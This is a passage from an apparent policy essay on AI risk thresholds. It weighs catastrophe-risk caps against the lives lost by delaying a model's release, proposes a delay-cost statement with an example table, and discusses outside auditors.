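A fixed limit isn't always the more cautious choice either. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project to cap the existential risk that each leading company may create, for example at 1% a month. A company that stayed at the cap would create an 11% risk over a year. Each month at the cap would mean 80 million expected deaths (1% of eight billion people), while about five million people die each month from all causes. So even if AI could prevent every death from other causes, weighing lives would justify a month's pause at about one-sixteenth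 of the cap, provided the pause removed that month's risk completely.

Gan also models what customers lose when a developer moves computing power from serving them to safety research. In one case, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the services they would have received over five years. Better evidence about how quickly safety research reduces risk would lower that loss.

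These researchers mostly agree that developers should not have the final say on thresholds. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice because the public would bear the harm, and would have companies set limits only until regulators do. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which 51% to 78% of experts wanted third parties to set the thresholds. Researchers agree less on how to choose the level. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still treats this as unresolved, and notes that developers measure marginal risk against different baselines. Raman and colleagues warn that if each new model is allowed to be slightly more dangerous than the last, the total risk can grow without limit.

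### What a statement of delay costs would contain

Whether benefits count when a regulator sets the limit or when a developer applies it, somebody has to estimate what people lose by waiting. The developer could publish a short statement whenever it holds back a model. For the example model, it might contain the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Length of the delay | Three months, with a 10% chance of six; work on later models continues |
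| Affected users | 2,000 laboratories and hospitals, which account for 200 of the 300 lives a month, and the general public |
| Next-best model | A public model that takes 20% longer on the same research tasks; a rival will probably match the new model in five months |
| Range of the estimate | 50 to 900 lives a month, with a best guess of 300 |
| Value at which the decision changes | About 240 lives a month |
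| Outside reviewer | A named organisation, its financial ties to the developer, and its main disagreements with the estimate |

The chance of an overrun raises the expected delay to 3.3 months, so the decision changes at 240 lives a month instead of 267. Because 240 is well inside the range, the developer can't tell from the evidence whether to wait, and should say so. A range of 5 to 50 would clearly justify the delay, and one of 1,000 to 5,000 would clearly rule it out. The width of the range matters less than whether it includes the value at which the decision changes.

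*Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends estimating how long each group of users would take to find a substitute. A large drug company may be able to switch to a rival's model within a week, while a small hospital has to wait for the general release. It also recommends measuring how much safeguards deter misuse separately from how much they hinder legitimate work, because a single score for the filters wouldn't show that they turn away vaccine researchers.

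The time spent preparing the statement should be proportionate to the importance of the decision. HSE warns of "paralysis by analysis", when people use the need for more information as an excuse to postpone a decision. For a two-week delay, a rough range and a list of the main users might be enough. After release, the developer can compare its forecast with how people use the model. Over several releases, outsiders could see whether the developer tends to exaggerate.

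*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how an outside reviewer might work. Auditors would see confidential information, disclose their financial ties, and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and the AI industry. Standard contracts would keep developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and findings would expire once the facts behind them changed. These audits would cover safety and security, so a reviewer assessing what is lost by delaying a model would also need people who understand medicine, science and the other fields affected. A drug company's scientists may know best how three months without the model would affect their work, but they also stand to gain from an early release, so they should supply evidence and let the reviewer judge it.
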